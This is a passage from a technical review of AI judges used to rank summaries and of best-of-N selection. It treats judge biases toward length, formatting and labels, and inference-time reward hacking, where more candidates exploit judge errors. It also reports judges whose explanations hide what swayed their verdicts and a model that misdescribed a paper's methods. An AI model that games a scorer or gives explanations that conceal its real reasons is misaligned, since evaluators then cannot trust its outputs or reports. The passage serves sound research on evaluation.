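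Formatting had an even larger effect. When given the same content in plain prose and in Markdown with headings, bullets and bold type, four of the five judges chose the Markdown version in 73% to 97% of 30 pairs. Two human annotators, one of them Soumik, chose it 57% of the time. If a base summariser sometimes writes bullet points, removing the formatting before judging is an easy precaution.

### Author labels and stated reasons

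*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested whether author labels sway how five judges, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compare summaries. In most of the tests, a single language model had written both summaries as paraphrases, so the judges had no good reason to prefer either. Two annotators checked 100 pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties. The researchers labelled one summary as the work of a language model and the other as the output of an older system that extracts sentences from the source.

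With a plain prompt and no labels, the judge Gemma-2-9B chose the first candidate 540 times and the second 460 times. With labels, it chose the candidate marked as a language model's work all 1,000 times, and the other four judges did so 750 to 1,000 times. When that label was moved to the other summary, the original winner still won 750 to 1,000 times, whereas a simple preference for the label should have reversed the verdicts. The labels clearly affected the judging, but the experiment does not establish that the judges favoured the named author. When the two texts were identical, labels made almost no difference, and the judges called a tie in 976 to 987 of 1,000 cases.

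Tapwal and colleagues measured how closely the wording of the explanations matched the labels, not whether the judges mentioned the labels' influence. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *The Judge Who Never Admits*. They gave six judges 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts, attached invented labels, and then swapped the labels. Source labels such as "human" or "LLM" shifted some verdicts, but the judges mentioned them in only about 0% to 2% of their explanations.

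Invented dates had a larger effect. Swapping the labels "1950" and "2025" on the creative texts moved Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 percentage points, and its explanations never mentioned the dates. Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-235B did mention the dates in about half of their explanations for factual answers, yet their verdicts still moved by more than 30 points. A judge's explanation is therefore weak evidence of what decided its verdict, and changing the input to see whether the verdict changes is a more reliable test.

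### What separates the more resistant judges

The best evidence for prompted judges comes from Liu and colleagues, who tested newer and much larger models. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi-K2.5 judged summaries of 11,499 sources, ranging from Chinese novels to EU legislation. Each judge saw six summaries at once, one by a person and five by the models. The researchers hid who wrote each summary, shuffled the order, defined marks of 1, 3 and 5 for each quality, and discarded each model's marks for its own summaries.

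The judges preferred human summaries to the models' summaries in 70% to 95% of comparisons. Crowd workers, who rated 1,820 of the same samples, gave similar results, preferring the human summaries in 66% to 90% of comparisons. When comparing pairs of summaries, the judges agreed with the crowd's majority 78.8% to 84.2% of the time on informativeness and 72.2% to 77.6% on conciseness. The human summaries were also shorter relative to their sources, so the judges were not simply rewarding length. However, the researchers controlled for position and self-preference but not for verbosity, and they did not test the judges on deliberately padded summaries. When they had GPT-5.4 summarise their paper, it wrongly reported that they had controlled for verbosity bias.

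These judges may have done so much better than those of Fang and colleagues because the models were far larger and the instructions more detailed. Fang's prompt asked only for the name of the best summary. The human summaries may also have been better. Model size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured padding almost as much as Llama 3.3-70B did in Soumik's test.

*AudioJudge* (2025), a study of judges for spoken replies, found that a preference for longer replies mainly affected pairs close in quality and barely changed the ranking of whole systems. Liu and colleagues compared summaries from different authors, which often differ a lot. Best-of-N compares several attempts by one summariser, and the final choice is usually among the closest of them. The agreement figures from Liu and colleagues may therefore be too optimistic for best-of-N.

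Tapwal and colleagues provide clearer evidence about prompts because they kept the judges the same. They padded one summary in each pair with redundant text and compared three prompts. The plain prompt called for a verdict and a short explanation. The criteria prompt listed accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency for the judge to consider. The evidence-first prompt required the judge to write notes on each quality, quote supporting passages, and then score the summaries from those notes alone.

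With the plain prompt, padding moved 4% to 11% of verdicts towards the padded summary. The criteria prompt raised this to between 9% and 14%, and the evidence-first prompt reduced it to between 0% and 2%. Rewriting a summary in a more confident tone had nearly the same effects. The prompts may differ because a list of criteria gives the judge more ways to justify preferring padding, for instance by calling it completeness, while quotations make the judge rely on what the texts contain. Checking a summary claim by claim extends the same idea.

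The evidence-first judges called a tie on 82% to 94% of the unlabelled pairs. Ties were appropriate for near-equal summaries, but a judge that seldom picks a winner will make few wrong picks for that reason alone. Before relying on such a prompt, a developer should confirm that the judge still picks the better summary when there is one. The study also reports no confidence intervals. Its results do not mean that criteria are always harmful, because Liu and colleagues gave their judges criteria without asking for quotations and still found good agreement with people, though they explicitly told the judges to lower the conciseness mark for padding.

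### Instructions about length

Whether a scorer gives higher scores to longer or shorter summaries can also depend on the kind of summary it was trained on. *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (2023) examined older automatic scorers built on language models. Most gave higher scores to longer summaries, but those fine-tuned on XSum's one-sentence summaries gave higher scores to shorter ones. The link between length and score was prominent when the scorers had no reference summary for comparison, as is usual in best-of-N.

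The MT-Bench prompt tells the judge to ignore length, but that doesn't show the instruction works. None of the four 2026 studies of summaries and padding compared the same judge with and without it. Liu and colleagues told their judges to disregard surface style, but did not test the effect of that wording separately. A judge that followed a length instruction too strictly could also fail to reward longer summaries for covering more of the source. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier research that attributed the higher win rates of longer replies mainly to their extra information.

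Related evidence suggests that judges can handle length poorly even when asked about it directly. In *ConCISE*, Ghafari, Kol and colleagues (2025) took answers to questions based on 50 Wikipedia pages and had GPT-4o write wordier versions with the same facts. They gave a model a definition of conciseness and asked it to choose the more concise answer in each pair. It agreed with human annotators only 39% of the time, which may be no different from guessing on so small a sample. Its scores from 0 to 10 did no better, with a correlation of −0.11 with human ratings.

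Ghafari and colleagues had more success measuring how much of an answer a model could remove. They had the model produce three shorter versions of each answer by paraphrasing it, extracting its most relevant sentences, and deleting every unnecessary word, then averaged the reductions in length. This measure agreed with people on 90% to 94% of pairs, depending on the model. They tested answers, not summaries, but the method could be a practical alternative to an instruction about length. A developer can have a model shorten each candidate, check that no facts were lost, and use the amount removed as a measure of padding.

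### A short audit

The audit should use real documents, candidate summaries from the base summariser, and a fixed model version, prompt and settings for the judge. About 100 documents are enough to find large faults.

1. Take two candidates for each document and have the judge compare them in both orders. Count how often the winner changes and whether the judge favours the first or the last position.
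2. For one candidate per document, write a padded version with no new facts and a shortened version that omits one important fact but still ends naturally. Compare each with the original in both orders. The judge should not favour the padded version, and it should prefer the original to the shortened one.
3. Change a name or number in the candidate so that it contradicts the source. Have the judge compare it with the original, once with the source document and once without. If the judge does no better with the source, it is relying on plausibility.
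4. Repeat the padding and shortening tests with an instruction to ignore length, and again with an evidence-first prompt. Keep a change only if it reduces the preference for padding and the judge still recognises missing content.
5. Ask readers who have the source to choose between the unedited candidates from step 1. Calculate the judge's agreement with them separately for pairs where they chose the longer summary and pairs where they chose the shorter one.

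*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* measures length bias as the difference between the two agreement rates in step 5. If the judge agrees with readers on 80% of pairs when they prefer the longer summary and 60% when they prefer the shorter, its length bias is +20 points. With 50 pairs in each group, the standard error is about 9 points, so a difference of 10 points could easily be due to chance. As with reward models, a new judge needs a new audit, and so does a new prompt. Some providers switch an existing model name to a newer version, so the model can change without the developer's knowledge.

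## Why more candidates magnify a judge's errors

The audits described so far measure a judge's preferences on pairs of summaries. Best-of-N selection applies the same preferences to a whole pool and keeps only the highest-scoring summary, so a preference that hardly shows in pairs can noticeably change which summaries win. The size of the change depends on N and on how the preferred feature varies with the score.

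### A linear model

Take all the summaries that the base summariser might write for one document, and suppose that the judge's score and some feature, such as length, are jointly normal. Each extra point of score then goes with the same average change in the feature, however high the score already is. If $Z$ is the score in standard units, the feature $F$ of a candidate is

$$F = \mu_F + \rho\,\sigma_F Z + e$$

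where $\mu_F$ and $\sigma_F$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation among the candidates, $\rho$ is its correlation with the score, and $e$ is the part of the feature that has nothing to do with the score. Selecting on the score leaves $e$ at zero on average. The winner is the candidate with the largest $Z$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[F_{\text{winner}}] - \mu_F = \rho\,\sigma_F\, m_N$$

where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal values. It is about 1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.77 for 16 and 2.34 for 64.

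If length correlates with the score at 0.3 and the candidates' lengths have a standard deviation of 10 words, winners will be about 3 words longer than the average candidate when N is 4, 5 words longer when N is 16 and 7 words longer when N is 64. When N is 64, the difference would be about 2 words with the correlation of 0.10 that Fein and colleagues measured on chat prompts, and about 17 words with the 0.72 from Singhal and colleagues' study.

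Only part of the extra length is bias. If true quality correlates with length at 0.2, a perfect judge would also pick summaries that are 4.7 words longer at N = 64, so only 2.3 of the 7 extra words would be bias.

The same formula applies to features that get worse. A judge that rewards specific details may reward some invented ones, which could give faithfulness a slightly negative correlation with the score. If that correlation is −0.1, faithfulness starts to fall with the second candidate and is 0.10, 0.18 and 0.23 standard deviations lower at N = 4, 16 and 64. If overall quality has a correlation of 0.5 with the score, it rises by 0.5, 0.9 and 1.2 standard deviations at the same values of N. Readers who gave only an overall rating would see the summaries improve steadily, even as they became less faithful.

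Even with 1,000 candidates, $m_N$ is only 3.24, and more than half of that shift has happened by N = 16.

In this model, as the number of candidates grows, a feature of the chosen summary keeps increasing if it correlates positively with the judge's score and keeps decreasing if it correlates negatively. True quality can rise to a peak and then decline only if its relation to the score changes among the highest scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) makes this argument about a judge whose score is true quality plus independent noise. If normally distributed noise were the judge's only fault, quality would always rise with the score, so the declines that Gao and colleagues observed must have another cause.

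### The winner's curse

Noise makes the winner's score misleading, even when it does not make the winner worse. The same effect occurs in auctions, where each bidder estimates what an item is worth and the highest bidder has usually overestimated it. In best-of-N, the top-scoring candidate is likely to be a good summary that the judge also happened to overrate.

If quality and noise are both normal and independent, the expected quality of a summary is a fixed fraction of its score, measuring both from their averages. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) uses this assumption to relate a reward model's accuracy to the quality lost in optimising against it. The fraction is the share of the score's variance that comes from quality:

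$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid \text{score} = s] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\, s$$

With a quality variance of 1 and a noise variance of 3, only a quarter of any rise in score is real.

| Candidates | Winner's score above average | Winner's true quality above average | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.06 | 0.51 | 1.54 |
| 16 | 3.53 | 0.88 | 2.65 |
| 64 | 4.69 | 1.17 | 3.52 |

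The judge's score overstates the winner's quality by more as N grows, which is a reason not to quote that score as evidence that the winners are good. But the winner from 64 candidates is still a better summary than the winner from 16, so the widening gap between score and quality is not in itself a reason to draw fewer candidates.

### Overshooting what readers want

One way for the relation to change is that the judge wants more of something than readers do. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, study this case with a model simple enough to solve. The task is to predict a number from some inputs. A trained model produces a spread of guesses around its own estimate, and the judge scores each guess by its squared distance from a target:

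$$r(y) = -(y - \mu_R)^2$$

The judge's target $\mu_R$ can differ from the right answer $\mu_T$, and the error of the selected guess is its squared distance from $\mu_T$.

This example applies the model to summary length, using invented numbers. The base summariser writes 30 words on average, with a standard deviation of 5. Readers prefer 34 words, but the judge scores 45-word summaries highest. With one candidate, the typical (root-mean-square) distance from the readers' ideal is 6.4 words. With four candidates, the summaries the judge picks average about 35 words, and the distance falls to 3.7. With 16, they average 39 words and the distance rises to 5.5. With 64, the distance is about 8. As N grows further, the average length of the chosen summaries approaches 45 words, 11 more than readers prefer.

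The judge and the readers both favor longer summaries up to 34 words. Between 34 and 45 words they disagree, and more of the winners fall in that range as the number of candidates grows. The correlation between the judge's scores and the readers' preferences would still look strong over all the candidates, because most of them are shorter than 34 words.

Halder and Pehlevan mainly analyse a softer form of selection, which draws the winner at random with better odds for higher scores. A temperature setting controls how strongly the score counts, and at zero the method becomes best-of-N. If the judge's target is close enough to the right answer, more candidates always reduce the error. If the target is far off, the error is lowest at some finite number of candidates and rises when many more are drawn. Lowering the temperature shrinks the set of judges for which more candidates always help,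 so strict best-of-N needs a more accurate judge than soft selection does. With a perfect judge, the error under best-of-N falls roughly as $1/N^2$.

Halder and Pehlevan checked the theory by having Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer grade-school mathematics problems and Mistral-7B-Instruct judge the answers using a simple prompt. The error was again lowest at a finite number of candidates. They describe the agreement with the theory as qualitative, and they did not test summaries.

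### Errors among the highest scores

Adding candidates can also lower quality when the judge has the right target, if it gives some bad answers very high scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. The average scores of correct and incorrect answers decide the outcome when there are few candidates, but the spread of scores matters more when there are many, because the group with the wider spread produces more extreme scores.

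Suppose that half the candidates are faithful and that the judge's scores for them average 1, with a standard deviation of 1. Its scores for the unfaithful candidates average 0, with a standard deviation of 1.5, perhaps because it gives low scores to obvious inventions and high scores to those that resemble useful detail. This judge would pick the faithful summary in 71% of pairs that contain one of each, a respectable audit result. The chance that the winner is faithful, calculated numerically, is as follows.

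| Candidates | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 64 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful winners | 50% | 61% | 64% | 64% | 50% | under 30% |

With 64 candidates, using the judge is no better than choosing at random, and with more it is worse. Of the summaries that score 2, 69% are faithful, compared with 37% of those that score 4.

For normally distributed scores, Yano and colleagues find that this rise and fall occurs when the correct answers have the higher mean and the incorrect ones the wider spread. They estimate $n^\star$, the number of candidates at which the best incorrect score catches up with the best correct one, from

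$$\log n^\star = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sigma_w - \sigma_c}\right)^2$$

where $c$ stands for correct and $w$ for wrong. In the example, $n^\star$ is $e^2$, or about 7. The formula gives a rough scale for the turning point and not the exact best N. It is also very sensitive to the two spreads. If the unfaithful summaries had a standard deviation of 1.25 instead of 1.5, $n^\star$ would be about 3,000.

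The shape of the judge's error distribution matters as well as its spread. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a very large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. When two independent heavy-tailed quantities add up to an extreme total, usually only one of them is extreme. If the judge's errors are heavy-tailed and true quality is not, an extreme score almost always results from an extreme error, so it is weak evidence of the summary's quality.

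A rare glitch in the judge has a similar effect over a practical range of pool sizes. Suppose one summary in a thousand contains a phrase that adds an enormous bonus to its score, whatever its quality. Such a summary appears in 0.4% of pools of four, 6% of pools of 64 and 63% of pools of 1,000, and the judge always picks one when the pool contains it.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about a filter that keeps only outputs scoring above a threshold, which closely resembles best-of-N with a large N. Both assume that the judge's errors are independent of quality. If the errors have sufficiently heavier tails than quality, the average quality of the outputs that pass returns to the unfiltered average as the threshold rises. If the errors instead have sufficiently light tails, average quality keeps rising, without limit if quality itself has no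 upper limit.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out the corresponding limits for best-of-N when true quality lies in a fixed range. The errors in the first three rows of the table are independent of quality.

| Judge's errors | Winner's average quality as N grows without limit |
|---|---|
| Normal | Rises to the top of the range |
| Laplace (exponential tails) | Levels off between the average and the top |
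| Heavy-tailed, such as Student's t | Returns to the average for a random candidate |
| Normal, but larger at some quality levels | Approaches the level where the errors are largest |

The last row is the most worrying for summaries because it doesn't require an unusual distribution. If the judge is most erratic on bad summaries, it will pick bad ones when given enough candidates, and the result will be worse than choosing at random. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, four of the six settings with this pattern showed a clear decline within 512 candidates. One failing judge still had a ranking accuracy of 0.828.

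The simulations also show that a fault may not appear until there are many candidates. Student's t distribution has heavier tails when it has fewer degrees of freedom. With six or fewer degrees of freedom, quality had clearly begun to fall by 512 candidates at every correlation tested. With 30, it was still rising at 512 candidates, although in theory it must eventually fall back to the average.

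It is less clear how common such faults are in real judges. Kwa and colleagues used the reward model Starling 7B to score 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat, and the scores looked approximately normal. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed but doesn't establish it, because the test covered the scores and not the errors. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of reward model and task, all with checkable answers and 32 responses per prompt. The top-scoring eighth of responses was worse than average in only six combinations, all of which involved writing code. Neither study tested summaries.

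### Quality by score percentile

These cases all fit one description. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so each score can be replaced by its percentile $u$, the fraction of the base summariser's output for that document that scores lower. (In reinforcement learning the spread of the scores matters too, because it affects how fast the model learns, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove.) A random candidate is equally likely to fall at any percentile. The best of $n$ candidates is below percentile $u$ only if all $n$ are, which has probability $u^n$. The winner's percentile therefore has density $n u^{n-1}$. If $q(u)$ is the average true quality of summaries at percentile $u$, the winner's expected quality is

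$$V(n) = \int_0^1 q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

As an example, let $q(u) = u - 0.5u^{20}$. Quality rises almost in step with the score until about the 89th percentile, where it reaches 0.84, and then falls to 0.5 at the very top. Because the average of $u^k$ under the winner's density is $n/(n+k)$,

$$V(n) = \frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{0.5\,n}{n+20}$$

| Candidates | Winner's average percentile | Winner's average true quality |
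|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.60 |

Quality is highest with eight candidates. With 64, more than half of the gain over a single summary is lost, even though the judge's score keeps rising. With unlimited candidates, quality would settle at 0.5, the value at the top end of the curve.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues define this pattern formally in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. Their definition covers any selection method with a strength setting $\theta$, where raising $\theta$ raises the expected score and moves the output further from the base model's. For best-of-N, $\theta$ is the number of candidates. Inference-time reward hacking occurs when there is a setting $\theta^\dagger$ beyond which expected true quality is always lower than at $\theta^\dagger$, even though the score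 keeps rising. The hacking threshold is the setting at which true quality peaks, which is eight in the example.

Their main theorem is about the shape of the quality curve as $\theta$ changes. It has two conditions on the selection method:

- For any two settings, the density under the stronger one divided by the density under the weaker one strictly increases with the score.
- The derivative of the log density with respect to $\theta$ is continuous in the score and strictly increases with it.

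Best-of-N meets both conditions. The ratio of the densities for $n_2 > n_1$ is $(n_2/n_1)\,u^{n_2-n_1}$, and the derivative of the log density with respect to $n$ is $1/n + \log u$. By the theorem, for any bounded, non-negative true quality, expected quality either moves in one direction throughout as $n$ grows or has exactly one turning point.

The theorem is too broad as stated. Adding a small group of excellent summaries at the extreme top of the example gives $q(u) = u - 0.5u^{20} + 0.5u^{1000}$, which is still bounded and non-negative. But expected quality now rises from 0.48 for one candidate to 0.75 for eight, falls to 0.62 for 128, and rises again to 0.96 for 10,000.

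Gui and colleagues prove that the curve of quality against the number of candidates, $V(n)$, has no more turns than the curve of quality against score percentile, $q(u)$. So if $q(u)$ turns at most once, $V(n)$ does too. If $q(u)$ never falls, adding candidates never lowers quality.

With that condition, the slope of $q(u)$ at its two ends determines which of four regimes applies. The names come from Khalaf and colleagues.

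| Regime | Slope at the lowest scores | Slope at the highest scores | Effect of stronger selection on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Up or flat | Up or flat | Rises throughout |
| Reward hacking | Up | Down | Rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | Down | Up | Falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | Down or flat | Down or flat | Falls throughout |

The regimes treat $n$ as continuous, but in practice it is a whole number starting at one. A curve can therefore have the slopes of the hacking regime even when adding candidates never raises expected quality. For example, if $q(u) = u(1-u)$, quality is highest at the median score. Expected quality is 1/6 with one or two candidates and falls with each additional candidate.

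Gui and colleagues also give the exact value of one more candidate. When $q$ is smooth,

$$V(n+1) - V(n) = \int_0^1 u^n (1-u)\, q'(u)\, du$$

The factor $u^n(1-u)$ is the probability that the first $n$ candidates are all below percentile $u$ and the next one is above it. It is largest at $u = n/(n+1)$. The effect of adding a seventeenth candidate therefore depends mostly on how quality changes around the 94th percentile, and the effect of adding a sixty-fifth depends mostly on how it changes around the 98th.

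Errors confined to the summaries a judge scores highest have little effect when there are few candidates. If the judge goes wrong only on its top 0.1% of summaries, the errors can change average quality by at most 1.6% of the quality range with 16 candidates, but by up to 63% with 1,000. Only one in 500 randomly drawn pairs would contain such a summary, so a judge can pass an audit of random pairs and still be unreliable when choosing among many candidates.

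### How far selection moves the output

Researchers often plot quality against the KL divergence between the winners and the base summariser's ordinary output, instead of against N. This lets them compare best-of-N with reinforcement learning, which has no N. If $\pi$ is the base summariser's distribution over summaries of a document and $\pi_N$ the distribution of winners, the divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_N \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_N}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_N(y)}{\pi(y)}\right]$$

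It is zero when selection changes nothing, and it grows as the winners become less typical of the base model.

The percentile argument gives its value in two lines. At percentile $u$, selection multiplies a summary's probability by $N u^{N-1}$, so the divergence is the winner's average of the logarithm of that factor:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\!\left(N u^{N-1}\right) du = \log N + (N-1)\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log u \, du$$

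The last integral equals $-1/N$, which leaves

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

For 4, 16 and 64 candidates, this is 0.64, 1.84 and 3.17 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Even the 2,048 candidates that Stiennon and colleagues drew give only 6.6 nats.

Many papers treated the formula as exact for language models until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two possible outputs, each with probability one half. Best-of-N can at most make the better output certain, which is a divergence of $\log 2$, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases.

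The derivation assumes that every candidate has its own percentile, which isn't true when outputs repeat. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula overestimates the divergence by at most $2N(N-1)\delta$ if no output has probability above $\delta$ and no two share a score. When the most likely summary has a probability of one in a million, the error at N = 64 is under 0.01. At a low sampling temperature, or with very short summaries, the same text may come up several times, and the true divergence can be much smaller than the formula gives.

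Mroueh (2024) explains in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that the divergence formula is exact when there are infinitely many possible outputs, each has its own score, and the scores are continuously distributed with no gaps. Tied scores also make the formula only an upper bound. In the extreme case, a prompted judge gives every candidate the same mark and ties are broken at random, so the base distribution is unchanged and the true divergence is zero.

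A small KL divergence does not make selection safe, because the formula depends only on N and not on how good the judge is. With 64 candidates and no ties, the divergence is 3.17 whether the judge is perfect, scores at random or ranks the summaries in reverse order of quality.

The divergence limits how much any feature can change, but only loosely. Mroueh proves that if the scores have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with scale $\sigma$, their average can rise by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. For 4, 16 and 64 candidates, this limit is 1.13, 1.92 and 2.52 standard deviations, slightly above the 1.03, 1.77 and 2.34 that normal scores gain. The same limit applies to both rises and falls in average faithfulness, if its tails are equally light. With 64 candidates, the divergence of 3.17 therefore rules out only a loss of faithfulness greater than about 2.5 standard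 deviations.

If the tails are heavy, even that limit disappears. Kwa and colleagues prove that a distribution can then have an arbitrarily high average score while its divergence from the base model is arbitrarily close to zero. Such a distribution produces extreme outputs, but only rarely. Suppose a model behaves like the base model 99% of the time and otherwise writes one particular summary that had a probability of one in a million under the base model. That summary is now 10,000 times as common, but the divergence is only about 0.08. This result mainly concerns reinforcement learning, where developers penalize KL divergence, hoping to limit the damage from a faulty reward model. Best-of-N cannot concentrate on one output so sharply, because it makes no summary more than N times as likely as before.

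Other measures of distance give more weight to the outputs that selection favours most. The chi-squared divergence averages the squared relative change in each output's probability, and Mroueh's formula for it under best-of-N is $(N-1)^2/(2N-1)$. Between 4 and 64 candidates it rises from 1.3 to 31, a factor of 24, while the KL divergence rises by a factor of five. A plot against KL divergence therefore places the largest numbers of candidates close together on the right, where a modest step along the axis can mean several times as many candidates.

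## What experiments show as the number of candidates grows

In theory, drawing more candidates can keep improving the winning summaries or eventually make them worse, depending on where the judge makes errors. Two experiments on TL;DR posts tested this with real reward models. In one, people judged winners chosen from as many as 2,048 candidates. In the other, other reward models scored winners chosen from at most 64.

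### Human preference with up to 2,048 candidates

Stiennon and colleagues drew candidates from a supervised summariser with 1.3 billion parameters and selected winners in four ways. Three used reward models: the final 1.3B and 6.7B models, and an earlier 1.3B model trained on about three-quarters as many comparisons. The fourth used ROUGE, an older automatic score that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written reference. ROUGE can't normally select summaries because a new document has no reference, but here it served as a weaker judge.

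People's preference for summaries selected with ROUGE peaked at fewer candidates, and at a substantially lower rate, than their preference for summaries selected with any of the reward models. As the number of candidates grew further, the summaries selected with ROUGE also got worse much faster. A number of candidates that is safe with one judge can therefore be far too many with another.

How often each measure agrees with labellers about which of two summaries is better explains part of the difference. On pairs from the same 1.3B summariser, ROUGE agreed with labellers 57.7% of the time, the smaller final reward model 65.8% and the larger 70.8%. On pairs from the 6.7B model trained by reinforcement learning, whose summaries are better, ROUGE's agreement fell to 49.9%, no better than guessing, while the larger reward model's fell to 62.3%. These pairs did not come from best-of-N, but they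 suggest that ROUGE works for separating bad summaries from decent ones and works poorly for separating decent ones from good ones, which is mostly what choosing among hundreds of candidates requires.

The pairs from the 1.3B summariser also allow a rough estimate of how much longer the winners became. The 6.7B reward model preferred the longer summary in 54.3% of them, and ROUGE did so in 58.6%. If length and score are jointly normal, a judge that picks the longer summary in a fraction $p$ of pairs has a correlation with length of

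$$\rho = \sin\!\big(\pi\,(p - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

which is 0.13 for the reward model and 0.27 for ROUGE. The largest of 2,048 standard normal values averages about 3.4. The linear model therefore predicts that the reward model's winners are about 0.5 standard deviations longer than the average candidate, and ROUGE's about 0.9.

Labellers chose the longer summary about as often as the reward model did on these pairs, so length bias probably had little effect on the results of this experiment. It might have mattered more with the 6.7B summariser, where the reward model chose the longer summary 3.4 percentage points more often than labellers did. By the same calculation, the winners from 2,048 candidates would be about 0.35 standard deviations longer than labellers' choices would justify. That may be an overestimate, because noise in individual votes pulls the rate at which labellers chose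 the longer summary towards 50%.

The final reward models had an advantage over an off-the-shelf judge because they were trained partly on best-of-N winners selected by earlier reward models. About 11,900 of their training comparisons (18%) included such a winner, and about 4,400 of these included one from a pool of 63 or more. When an earlier model overrated some kind of bad summary, labellers were shown examples that it had selected and could reject them. The earlier 1.3B model was trained on no winners from pools larger than 63. It also had less training data overall, so comparing it with the final model would not show how much the winners helped.

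### Judges that differ only in their random seeds

In the Google study *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much a winner's score depends on the judge that chose it. They trained many nearly identical reward models and had each one score the winners chosen by the others.

They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes: base (220 million parameters), large (770 million) and XL (3 billion). The five versions differed only in the random seed, which determines the initial parameters and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each version five times on the TL;DR comparisons, again with different seeds, to get 25 reward models of each size. Reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. The XL models, for example, averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

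The standard loss leaves the zero point of each document's scores arbitrary, so the researchers added a small term that pushed the two scores in each training pair to sum to zero. This made scores from different judges comparable.

A fine-tuned T5-large model wrote the candidate summaries. One reward model chose the best summary from each pool, and the other reward models of the same size scored that summary. The table below gives the average scores for the XL reward models. The selecting model scored its choices higher than a single random summary, and the last column gives the share of that gain that did not appear in the scores from reward models with different pretraining.

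| Candidates | Selecting judge | Judges with the same pretraining | Judges with different pretraining | Gap between selecting judge and different pretraining | Unconfirmed share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.25 | 1.16 | 0.15 | 24% |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 | 0.27 | 24% |
| 8 | 2.16 | 2.00 | 1.81 | 0.35 | 24% |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 | 0.43 | 24% |
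| 32 | 2.69 | 2.46 | 2.20 | 0.48 | 24% |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 | 0.53 | 24% |

The summary selected from 64 candidates scores 2.21 points higher than a random summary according to the selecting judge, but only 1.68 points higher according to outside judges with different pretraining. The gap between these gains more than triples from 2 candidates to 64, but it hardly changes as a share of the gain, as the linear model predicts. The outside judges' scores are still rising at 64 candidates, although each doubling adds less. Going from one candidate to two adds 0.49 points, while going from 32 to 64 adds 0.15.

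The smaller judges fit the linear model less exactly. As the number of candidates grows from 2 to 64, the unconfirmed share rises from 24% to 26% for the large judges and from 17% to 20% for the base judges. So among their top scores, slightly more of each further gain is specific to the judge.

The XL judge's scores show no sign of heavy tails. If they were normally distributed, with the spread implied by the judge's gain at two candidates, the gain at 64 would be 2.64 points. The actual gain was 2.21, so very high scores are rarer than a normal distribution would produce. This comparison is informative only up to roughly the top 1% or 2% of summaries, because pools of 64 seldom include rarer, higher-scoring ones.

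Assuming equal spreads, a constant unconfirmed share of 24% implies that the scores of two XL judges with different pretraining correlate at about 0.76 within a document. If the scores are also normally distributed, the judges would agree on 77.5% of pairs. They chose the same summary from pools of two 78.1% of the time, so this simple model describes them well.

Even so, judges with different pretraining often choose different winners from larger pools. Two such XL judges pick the same summary from 16 candidates 40% of the time, and from 64 candidates 26% of the time, where chance agreement would be 1.6%. At all three judge sizes, they disagree on the best of 16 more than half the time. The average quality of the winners may be much the same whichever judge is used, but the summary a particular reader receives, including any mistake in it, often depends on a random seed.

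### How much outside agreement is worth

The confirmed 76% of the gain may not all be real improvement. All of these judges were trained on the same human comparisons, so if that training made them all favor longer summaries, they would agree in scoring a longer summary higher even when it was no better.

Agreement between judges can be misleading. At 64 candidates, about 80% of a base judge's gains also appear when another base judge scores the winners, a higher share than among the XL judges. But when Eisenstein and colleagues scored the winners with a larger reward model, T5-XXL, the base judges' winners did far worse than the XL judges' winners. T5-XXL was 79.5% accurate on held-out comparisons. The table gives the win rate, which is how often T5-XXL scored the best-of-64 winner above an ordinary summary from the same summariser.

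| Selecting judge | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Win rate of its best-of-64 winners |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 65.8% | 68.5% |
| Large | 69.3% | 79.2% |
| XL | 71.4% | 85.3% |

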